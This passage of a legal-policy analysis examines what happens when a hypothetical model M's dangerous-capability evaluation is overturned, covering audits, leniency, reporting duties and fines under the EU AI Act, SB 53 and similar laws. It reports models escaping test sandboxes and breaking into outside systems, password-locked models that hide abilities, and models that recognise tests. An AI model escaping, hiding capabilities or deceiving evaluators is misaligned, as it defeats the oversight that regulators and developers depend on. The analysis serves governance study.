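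The audit may still be correct after the finding is overturned. If the developer promised only prompting and repeated attempts in its framework, and did both, the auditor was right to report compliance. If the developer also promised fine-tuning but didn't do it, the auditor missed a violation that could cost the developer up to $1 million in California, for example. The law sets no penalty for the auditor's mistake.

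No provision of the Illinois law makes a clean audit binding on the attorney general or a court, or protects a developer for having one. The law's duties add to those under other laws, and it leaves existing remedies intact, although it gives injured people no right to sue for violations of the law itself. A developer that declares its intention to follow a designated federal law does count as compliant with the Illinois law, to the extent that it actually meets the federal requirements. The legislators wrote no similar clause for audits, which makes it harder to argue that an audit has such an effect by implication.

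A clean audit could still help a developer under the law's good-faith exception, which matches the one in SB 53. A developer that claimed in January 2029 to have followed its framework could point to the December report. After May 1, that report would not excuse repeating a claim that M could not reach the threshold, because the auditor never tested whether it could.

The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and a summary within 30 days of receiving it, but the law does not require the auditor to revise the report if new evidence appears. The clean report could therefore stay unchanged on the developer's website until the next yearly audit, about seven months after the 61% result.

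### Whether a clean audit should bind the authority

California lawmakers considered giving certificates much more force. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a March 2025 version of the bill that would have given developers civil immunity for harm from models certified by a state-designated private body. The enacted law contains no such immunity.

There are serious arguments for letting an audit bind the authority. Audits are expensive and expose confidential work, so developers have less reason to pay for a thorough one if the authority can ignore it. Authorities may also lack the staff to repeat the tests. When the Code's chairs finished it, they supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, according to the statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It also seems unfair to penalize a developer for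 relying on an auditor the state had approved.

As with good-faith testing, fairness is a reason not to penalize the developer for the period before it learned of the mistake, but it is not a reason to stop the authority from acting on the new result. If a clean audit of M bound the Commission completely, it could not require new safeguards even after the 61% result.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings are valid, and that findings lapse automatically when key assumptions no longer hold. For M, one condition could be that no public method raises a comparable model's score by 12 points or more. In the original example, an auditor that looked for such methods might have withheld its approval.

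European medical device law has a rule for auditors that receive contrary evidence. The French company PIP made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or test devices, but that a certifier had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if there was evidence that a device might not comply. A similar rule for AI would require M's auditor to reopen its review once it learned of the 61%. Neither the California nor the Illinois laws expressly impose that duty.

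The most serious objection is that developers choose and pay their auditors. SB 813 and the Illinois law both prohibit fees that depend on the result, but auditors still want to be rehired. Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from M's developer and has a 90% chance of keeping the contract after a clean report but only 60% after a critical one. A critical report would then cost it $900,000 in next year's expected fees. Making clean audits binding would increase the pressure to be lenient, because a lenient audit would then also protect the developer from penalties.

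Evidence from another industry suggests that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can help reduce false reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The result may not carry over fully to AI. An honest auditor with a working instrument will usually get the right pollution reading, but an honest auditor without the tuning method would still have measured 38% for M.

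Brundage and colleagues call for stronger safeguards than the new laws contain. These include standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, other ways of paying auditors, and an oversight body that can revoke their accreditation. California's registry provides weaker oversight because it publishes information that auditors supply about themselves, and the agency investigates only after a complaint.

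With safeguards like these, if the authority assigned the auditor and the developer gave the auditor full access, the authority could reasonably accept a clean audit as settling only whether the developer tested carefully up to the audit date. M's developer might then escape a penalty for the eight months, but it would still have to reassess M and add safeguards after May 1.

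## Leniency for developers who report what they missed

A clean audit helps a developer when an outsider proves it wrong. Suppose instead that M's developer discovers the mistake itself. On May 1, 2026, eight months after the release, its staff try the published tuning method on M and get 61%, and nobody outside the company knows. The developer can tell the authorities and risk a fine and stricter duties, or it can keep quiet.

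Leniency is a reduced penalty for a party that reports its own breach or error. A developer that asks for leniency admits that it broke a rule, whereas one that claims a safe harbor argues that it met the conditions and owes nothing. Leniency can therefore cover careless developers, whom a well-drafted safe harbor would exclude. The error clause in California's SB 1047 combined features of both by treating a developer that reported its mistake in time as if it had complied.

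### The economic case for leniency

The standard argument for leniency comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose M's developer has a 25% chance of being caught and would then be fined €12 million. Its expected fine if it stays silent is €3 million. If the authority sets the fine for developers that report themselves slightly below €3 million, they will prefer to report. The expected fine barely changes, so fines still deter carelessness about as well as they would without leniency.

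Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains from self-reporting. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect those who report, and the parties bear less risk because they trade a small chance of a large fine for a smaller but certain one.

The scheme works only if the authority keeps looking for developers that stay silent. If it relied on reports and cut back its investigations until the chance of detection fell to 5%, staying silent would cost a developer only €600,000 on average, and it would have no financial reason to report and pay €3 million.

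The argument also assumes that the party knows what it did. A factory manager who orders workers to dump waste in a river knows this at once, but M's developer learned of its mistake only by running another test. A leniency rule for AI therefore has to encourage developers to report such results without discouraging them from running the tests.

### The EPA's Audit Policy

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered leniency to companies that report their own violations. Its Audit Policy divides a penalty into two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one for the money the company saved by not complying. A company that meets nine conditions pays nothing for the first part (EPA, 2021). The agency can still collect the second, so a company should not profit from breaking the rules.

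The company must have found the violation through an audit or a systematic compliance program, not through monitoring the law already requires. It must report the violation in writing within 21 days, and before the agency or an outsider would probably have found it. It usually has 60 days from discovery to correct the problem, and it must take steps to prevent another violation and cooperate with the agency. The policy excludes repeat violations, breaches of existing orders or settlements, and violations that caused serious actual harm or may have presented an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment.

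EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) extended the reporting deadline from 10 days to 21. The 21 days start when anyone working for the company has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has occurred or may have occurred. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by keeping the news from its executives.

A company that found the violation by chance but meets every other condition still gets a 75% reduction. In either case, the EPA generally won't recommend criminal charges against the company, and it does not routinely ask for audit reports.

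The EPA still described these incentives as available in March 2021. The policy is guidance, so the EPA can rewrite or withdraw it without an act of Congress. According to the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor, nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, and the EPA refused a reduction because of serious harm or endangerment fewer than a dozen times. In one of those cases, a chemical release forced a community to evacuate, and in another, an employee died.

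That low number could mean that the agency is generous or that companies rarely report dangerous violations. Two studies offer evidence for the second explanation. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations disclosed under the policy with those the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more likely to concern missing reports than emissions. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 companies that regulators had caught and that had not used it. It also found that companies used the policy more for violations of reporting rules than for serious emissions or permit violations.

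This is discouraging for AI, because an overturned finding about dangerous capabilities is more like an undisclosed emission than a late form. A developer may readily admit that it filed a test summary three weeks late but hesitate to report that its model can break into networks.

### Whether companies that reported later did better

Toffel and Short studied whether companies that report their violations go on to run cleaner plants or merely improve their image. The 2008 version of their *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* covers US plants subject to the Clean Air Act. They matched each plant that disclosed a violation with non-disclosing plants in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. The matched sample had 19,986 plants, of which 688 had disclosed a violation. They compared how the two groups changed from two years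 before the disclosure to five years after it.

They measured environmental performance by counting accidental or otherwise abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank. After disclosure, these fell by 20% relative to the matched plants, or about 0.35 fewer releases a year, compared with an average of 1.7 before. Inspections fell by 17%, even though the EPA had not promised disclosers fewer inspections.

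| Change after disclosure, relative to matched plants | Abnormal releases | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All disclosing plants | −20% | −17% |
| Plants with clean records | −23% | −23% |
| Plants with recent violations | −7%, not statistically significant | No significant change |

The improvement was therefore concentrated in plants that already had clean records. The difference between the two groups' release figures is only weakly significant (p = 0.06), so the study doesn't prove that plants with bad records gained nothing. Matching also can't rule out that some plants hired better environmental managers and so both disclosed more and spilled less, in which case the policy would explain little of the improvement. The release figures depend on honest reporting, because the plants report them to the EPA themselves.

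In the 2011 journal version, Toffel and Short again concluded that disclosers improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators were right to inspect them less.

For AI, this suggests that an authority should treat a self-report as better evidence about a developer with a good testing record than about one with a history of careless tests. The analogy is weaker on prevention, because a plant that audits its equipment can repair a tank and prevent the next spill, while a developer that retests an old model learns something about its testing but does not make the model safer.

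Researchers disagree about what prompts companies to report. Toffel and Short cite earlier work finding that plants disclosed more often after heavier regulatory scrutiny, as Kaplow and Shavell's argument would predict. The study of 551 disclosers found no evidence that inspections increased use of the policy. But it compared these companies with ones that regulators had already caught, so inspections may have been common in both groups.

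Very generous rules can also increase the harm they are meant to reduce. Guerrero and Innes compared US states' laws on environmental audits between 1989 and 2003. Laws that kept audit findings confidential or gave companies limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while more sweeping immunity increased it because companies had less reason to prevent pollution.

### A duty to report and DuPont's silence

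A law can also punish a company for failing to report a risk. Under section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must inform the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. EPA guidance allows 30 days. The duty applies even if the chemical has not yet hurt anyone and the company broke no rule by making it.

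DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. According to the EPA, the company had evidence in 1981 that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby, and later found it in public drinking water near the plant. The agency learned of this about two decades later, after a lawyer representing a local cattle farmer in a lawsuit against DuPont obtained internal documents and sent them to regulators. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a penalty of $10.25 million and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. The EPA said the penalty was the largest civil administrative one it had ever obtained under a federal environmental law.

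DuPont did not report despite the duty, and the information came out only through an unrelated lawsuit. The settlement was less than 0.1% of the company's yearly sales, which exceeded $25 billion at the time. The strength of a reporting duty depends on the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone discovers the failure to report.

A duty of this kind also applies only to companies that have the information, so a company that never studies its chemical has nothing to report. The EPA has combined the duty with leniency at least once. In 1991 it invited companies to search their files for studies they should have submitted earlier. Participants paid fixed penalties for each overdue study, up to $1 million per company, and the agency received thousands of studies.

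If AI law had a duty like section 8(e), M's developer would have had to report by May 31, 2026. The 61% result reasonably supports the conclusion that M is above the threshold, and the duty would have applied even if no attacker had ever used M.

### What AI laws offer or demand

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 guarantees a lower penalty to a developer that reports a capability its own tests missed. Article 99 of the AI Act comes closest. It governs fines by national authorities, mainly for AI systems, and requires them to consider whether, and to what extent, the company itself notified them of the breach. Article 101, under which the Commission fines providers of general-purpose models, does not list self-reporting as a factor. It requires the Commission to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, as well as commitments the provider made in a code of practice.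 The Commission could still reduce a fine because of a prompt report, but M's developer could not count on it.

SB 53 bases the penalty on the severity of the violation and offers no reduction for reporting it. The Texas law goes further than leniency by providing a defense against liability, but it doesn't regulate dangerous capabilities.

M's developer would also rarely have to report the discovery as an incident. SB 53 requires developers to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, but a high score on practice hacking tasks does not fit any of the law's four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

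The law doesn't cover some much more serious events either. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal hacking test escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because the attack did not cause the kinds of harm the law covers and happened during a safety evaluation. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

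In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal would cover behavior by a model that could get past another organization's security and expose that organization's confidential data. At the time, it was unclear whether lawmakers could make the change before their session ended. The amendment would probably not help with overturned findings, since it concerns what a model does to others and M only solved practice tasks.

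SB 53 does have one indirect route for reporting a revised finding. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. If the developer of a large enough version of M reassessed this risk after the 61% result, the new finding might appear in its next summary, but a developer that didn't redo the assessment would have nothing to add.

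The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Discovering the hidden ability in a test causes none of these. However, if M is already a systemic-risk model, signatories of the Code of Practice must update their Model Report to account for M's 61% result, even though nobody has been harmed.

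### Leniency for Model M

Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would have to follow established best practices to qualify, and the protection should not leave a gap in liability. This would help an outside team that found M's hidden ability, but the developer's own report could be protected on similar conditions. They also propose event-triggered reviews. After the developer reported the 61% result, an auditor could review the original test records and confirm the date of the discovery.

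Leniency applies only if there was a breach, so this example uses the version of M trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, whose developer accepted its classification as a systemic-risk model but did not try the published tuning method. Suppose the Commission would normally fine the developer €12 million, of which €10 million reflects the seriousness of the breach and €2 million the money it saved on testing and safeguards. Under a rule copied from the EPA's, the developer would have until May 22 to report the problem and until June 30 to correct it.

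| What M's developer does | Fine |
|---|---|
| Finds the 61% in a routine retest and meets every condition | €2 million |
| Finds it by chance and meets every other condition | €4.5 million |
| Reports only after an outside team has published the same result | €12 million |
| Stays silent, and the Commission finds out | €12 million or more |
| Stays silent, and nobody finds out | None |

With a fine of €12 million for silence, a developer that qualifies for the full reduction is better off reporting if the chance of discovery is above one in six. However, a developer that reports must also add safeguards. If these cost €3 million, reporting costs €5 million in total, while being caught costs €15 million for the fine and the safeguards, so the chance of discovery must be above one in three. Outside testers can therefore make leniency more effective even if they never test M, because the developer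 has to consider that they might.

The full reduction may be too generous to careless developers. A developer that saved €2 million by neglecting its tests and later repaid €2 million would break even if it reported itself, and would come out ahead if it never retested M. The Commission could keep part of the €10 million when the developer had ignored a published method, and waive all of it only when the original tests were sound, if such cases involve a breach at all.

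The EPA's exclusion of violations found through legally required monitoring would also need to change. It would shut out almost every provider of a systemic-risk model, since Article 55 already requires them to evaluate their models and assess risks continuously. The exclusion for "imminent and substantial endangerment" would need to change too, because a model that has passed a threshold for dangerous capability may present such a danger. A strict authority could then refuse leniency for the discoveries it most needs to hear about. It would make more sense to exclude cases where someone had already used the model to cause serious harm.

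The duty to correct the violation is also hard to apply to a model. A factory can close a leaking valve within 60 days, but retraining may not reliably remove M's ability to hack, and the developer cannot recall any downloaded copies of the weights. The rule should require a corrected risk assessment and working safeguards by June 30, since the developer can deliver those.

The exclusion of repeat violations fits well without changes. If the developer released another model in 2027 and again left fine-tuning out of its tests, it should pay the full fine, however promptly it reported the mistake.

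Cutting fines doesn't work in a case like the original M, trained with 8 × 10^24 operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, its developer breached no duty during the eight months, so there is no fine to reduce. Reporting the 61% would only expose the developer to a designation, with strict duties that start at once. Developers that report themselves could instead get more time, such as a four-month compliance window, on condition that they add interim safeguards within two weeks. Developers whose mistakes were exposed by an outside team would get no window. Lawmakers would have to create the window, but the Commission could promise in the meantime not to pursue fines for those four months.

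## Penalties for careless or misrepresented testing

How much leniency saves a developer depends on the size of the fine. The €12 million fine in the last example was invented. The real maximum depends on which law applies to M, how large its developer is and what the developer did wrong.

### Degrees of fault

A developer is not at fault when a sound test misses a capability. Careless testing is the least serious wrong, and misreporting is worse and comes in two degrees. A misleading report gives true figures but leaves out something that changes their meaning, such as the fact that nobody tried fine-tuning the model. A false report contains a statement the developer knows is untrue, such as a score calculated after deleting the runs above 50%.

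In the table, the AI Act applies to the version of M trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, whose provider has the duties that apply to systemic-risk models. SB 53 applies to a version above California's compute threshold.

| Fault | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound miss | No fine | No penalty |
| Careless test | Fine for a negligent breach of the duty to evaluate | Penalty if the developer's framework promised the missing step, or if it made unreasonable claims based on the test |
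| Misleading report | Fine if the developer gave the report to the Commission | Penalty, unless the good-faith exception applies |
| False report | As for a misleading report, but probably a higher fine | Penalty, with no exception |

The AI Act does not define negligence, but a data protection case suggests a strict test. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew that it was breaking the rules. The authority need not show that managers knew what their staff were doing. If the same test applies to AI, M's developer would gain little by arguing that its executives did not know about the tuning method.

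### The European maximum

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the text on fines. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have intentionally or negligently done one of the following:

- infringed the Act's rules for such providers;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
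- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested, such as reducing a risk;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

M's developer has a turnover of €2 billion, so its maximum fine is €60 million. The €15 million figure matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. Freshfields, a law firm, reads the percentage as applying to the turnover of the whole corporate group. If M's developer belonged to a group with €40 billion in sales, its maximum would be €1.2 billion. The maximum also depends on which year counts as the "preceding" one, which in EU competition cases is normally the year before the decision. On that reading, if M's developer tripled its turnover during the investigation, its maximum would be €180 million.

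The Act sets the same maximum fine for misleading the Commission as for neglecting the tests, so a provider of a general-purpose model can't lower that maximum by hiding a bad test or keeping the Commission's evaluators out. By contrast, national authorities, which enforce most of the rules for AI systems, can fine a company at most €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading them, according to Mondaq. For M's developer, that would be €20 million.

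The rule on information also covers the original M, trained with 8 × 10^24 operations. Its developer had no duty to run state-of-the-art evaluations before the designation, so the Commission could not fine it for a careless test during the eight months. But the Commission can request information from any provider of general-purpose models, and it could fine the developer up to €60 million for wrongly replying that it had elicited M's full capabilities. A false claim on the developer's website is harder to punish, because the rule probably covers only what a provider tells the Commission.

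The Commission must keep a fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, as well as any commitments the provider made in a code of practice or in talks with the Commission about a systemic risk. Article 101 does not state that these commitments lower the fine. A signatory that followed most of the Code has a good argument for a reduction, but one that advertised its commitment to thorough elicitation and then skipped fine-tuning may have given the Commission a reason for a higher fine. A developer that corrected its mistake quickly would have to argue that this made the breach shorter or less serious.

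The duties for general-purpose models took effect a year before Article 101, which has applied only since August 2, 2026. EU law forbids retroactive penalties, so the Commission probably cannot fine a provider for conduct that ended before that date. If the developer of the larger M corrected its assessment by June 30, 2026, as in the leniency example, it would probably owe no fine. If it was still relying on the 38% in August, the Commission could fine it for the period from August 2 onward.

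*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs the procedure. The European Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. It can also reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. If it closed a case against M's developer in 2027 because of a test record that omitted the failure to fine-tune, an outside result in 2028 could lead it to reopen the case. The regulation also sets limitation periods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, so the Commission cannot wait indefinitely. If a provider appeals, the Court of Justice can increase the fine as well as cancel or reduce it.

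### The American maximums

Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) reproduces the penalty section of SB 53. A large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it does any of these things:

- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
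- fails to comply with its own framework.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty section covers only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

Earlier proposals were much harsher. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The vetoed SB 1047 would have set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53: The First Frontier AI Law, Explained*. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

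SB 53 does not cover the original M, whose training compute is 8% of the law's threshold. The developer's own later fine-tuning counts toward the total, but it would have to add more than 9.2 × 10^25 operations, over 11 times the compute of the original training, to bring M under the law. Until then, the developer could publish a false score for M without breaking SB 53.

At 2 × 10^26 operations, M would be a frontier model, and its developer, with a turnover of €2 billion, would have all of the law's duties for large developers. Suppose the developer promised in its framework to fine-tune models before release, skipped that step, claimed to have followed the framework anyway, and announced that M could not reach the threshold. The attorney general could allege three violations and seek up to $3 million, a little over 0.1% of the developer's yearly turnover.

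The developer might argue that its statement about the threshold did not concern catastrophic risk. For cyberattacks, SB 53 limits that term to attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A false statement that M couldn't help a human hacker may therefore fall outside the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

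New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and as amended uses the same size thresholds as SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office listed maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from the $10 million and $30 million the legislature had originally approved. Illinois's SB 315 has similar rules that apply in addition to other laws, so one false claim about the large version of M could lead to cases in California, New York and Illinois.

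| Law | M at 8 × 10^24 operations | M at 2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Up to €60 million, but not for careless testing before designation | Up to €60 million, including for careless testing |
| SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | None | Up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one |

These state penalties are small compared with what a developer can save. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that stronger security for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Even the €2 million that M's developer saved in the leniency example is more than the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. A developer that expected to pay for only one violation would still save money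 even if it was certain to be caught.

Penalties under general consumer law can be larger. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation for misleading business practices and has no compute threshold. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants, counting a very large number of them as separate violations. If M's developer had assured 10,000 Californian customers that M could not hack, the same approach would allow up to $25 million. The law would not apply if the developer had misled only regulators.

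### The Commission's first questions

By late November 2026, the Commission had sent requests for information under its new powers but had announced no fine. It sent the first requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Mondaq's date of August 29 is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on August 26. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, which include evaluation.

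A second inquiry concerns the summer's accidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had briefed the Commission before its powers took effect, according to a report carried by Euronext. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

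Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. M never escaped, so even on the official's view the Commission could not fine its developer for the careless test alone. It would have to fine the developer for putting M on the market without an adequate evaluation.

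On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She described a formal investigation as a possible next step (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). If the Commission learned of some break-ins at other companies from the press, it is even less likely to notice a weak test that harmed nobody.

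### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it treated as High risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

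OpenAI replied that the framework requires these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, but said the model had not shown such autonomy and the company was complying with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported the law, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

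If Calvin is right, the High rating alone required the safeguards, so OpenAI's test results are irrelevant. Otherwise, OpenAI's defense depends on its finding that the model's autonomy was below the threshold. The company based that finding on proxy tests reviewed by its internal experts, and it acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project objects that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

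A later test could therefore overturn the finding, which would mean OpenAI lacked safeguards that its framework required, even as OpenAI interprets it. Whether that would be a violation depends on the framework's wording. A framework can require safeguards for any model that has an ability, or only for models in which the developer has found it. Under the second wording, a developer that tested less carefully would have fewer duties.

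The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen was fined far more because investigators could show that it had designed cars to cheat an official emissions test. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and the length of the drive. The software fully applied the pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

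In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published on-road emissions measurements that showed the discrepancy. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiracy and obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Volkswagen's turnover in 2016 was about €217 billion, so a 3% ceiling like the one in Article 101 would have allowed a fine of about €6.5 billion. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so reaching $4.3 billion would take 4,300 violations.

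The closest equivalent in AI is a model that its developer has trained to fail dangerous tasks unless the prompt contains a password, as Hofstätter and colleagues did for research. An outside team might expose such a model by testing it in ways the developer had not prepared for, much as the university researchers did by driving the cars. Fine-tuning would be a good choice, since it worked in Hofstätter and colleagues' research.

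M's developer did not need such a trick. Volkswagen had to pass an official test, but M's developer chose its own and could get a low score simply by making little effort, which leaves no incriminating code in the product. A difference between test results and ordinary use is also weaker evidence of intent for an AI model than for a car, because some models recognize tests without anyone having trained them to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this.

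When a manufacturer applies for approval of a car, it must disclose software that changes the car's pollution controls. Volkswagen had not done so, and the civil case against it did not depend on motive. A similar rule for AI would require developers to disclose any training that lowers scores on capability tests and every known elicitation method they left out of their testing.

### Proving that a developer held back

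The Commission can fine a developer for negligence without proving that it deliberately weakened its elicitation. Intent would make the breach more serious, and in California it would rule out the good-faith exception. Intent is hard to prove because testers also stop early for innocent reasons, such as a launch date, a limited budget or a belief that more work would add little.

The most useful evidence is a comparison of how the developer treated different tests. Suppose M's product team used the published tuning method to raise an advertised coding score, while the safety team left it out of the hacking tests. This would show that the company knew the method and had the resources to use it. But the safety team may have left it out only because it had not talked to the product team.

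One piece of evidence like this is rarely sufficient. Suppose that 5% of developers with an overturned finding held back on purpose, and that such a difference between teams appears in 80% of those cases and 20% of innocent ones. Finding it raises the probability of intent from 5% to about 17%. Suppose investigators also find a message telling testers to stop when M's score approached 50%, and that such messages are six times as common in deliberate cases as in innocent ones. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability rises to about 56%, which would barely satisfy an ordinary civil court. These invented figures illustrate why a regulator needs internal documents as well as test results.

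SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations to the attorney general. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so an outside tester ordered to stop would be less likely to report it. The EU's AI Office has opened its own whistleblower channel, according to Mätzler.

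A series of scores can also be suspicious. Suppose a developer's honest results would be spread evenly between 30% and 70%. If the scores were independent, the chance that four models in a row would score between 45% and 50%, just below the threshold, would be one in 4,096. A real developer's scores would not be independent, because each model builds on the last, so this pattern would justify an investigation but not a fine.

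The Commission can also repeat the test. Its procedural regulation lets it demand access to a model's weights and source code, including all the access the provider's employees have, and make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It can appoint independent experts after considering any contracts they had with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. If the experts followed the developer's records exactly and got 52% instead of 38%, the records would probably be false or incomplete. If they got 38%, the records would be accurate, but the Commission would still have to find out why the developer had stopped there.

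Uuk reports that an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asks the EU to build this capacity, because the strictest duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. Until it does, the Commission could avoid much of the dispute about motive by requiring M's developer to list every elicitation method it had considered and explain why it left any out. If the developer claimed never to have heard of the tuning method, an internal email about it could prove this false, and the Commission could fine the developer for the false answer alone.

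## Restricting or withdrawing a model already released

A fine punishes M's developer for how it tested M, but M can still break into computers after the developer has paid. To reduce that danger, an authority has to act on the model itself. It has four kinds of measure:

- Added safeguards leave M on sale but block dangerous uses, for example by filtering requests or switching off fine-tuning.
- Restricted access limits M to certain customers, such as companies whose identity the developer has checked.
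- Withdrawal stops the developer from supplying M to anyone else.
- Recall reaches the copies that people already have, by getting them back or disabling them.

The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the products built on models, so their meaning for a model depends on how the developer supplies it. If M is hosted, it runs on the developer's own computers and customers send it requests over the internet. Nobody else has a copy, so switching M off both withdraws and recalls it. If M is open-weight, anyone can download its weights and run them, and the developer cannot switch off those copies.

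### Steps before the Commission can request a withdrawal

The Commission normally starts by asking a provider for information under Article 91. According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists that these requests always come first. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can test the model.

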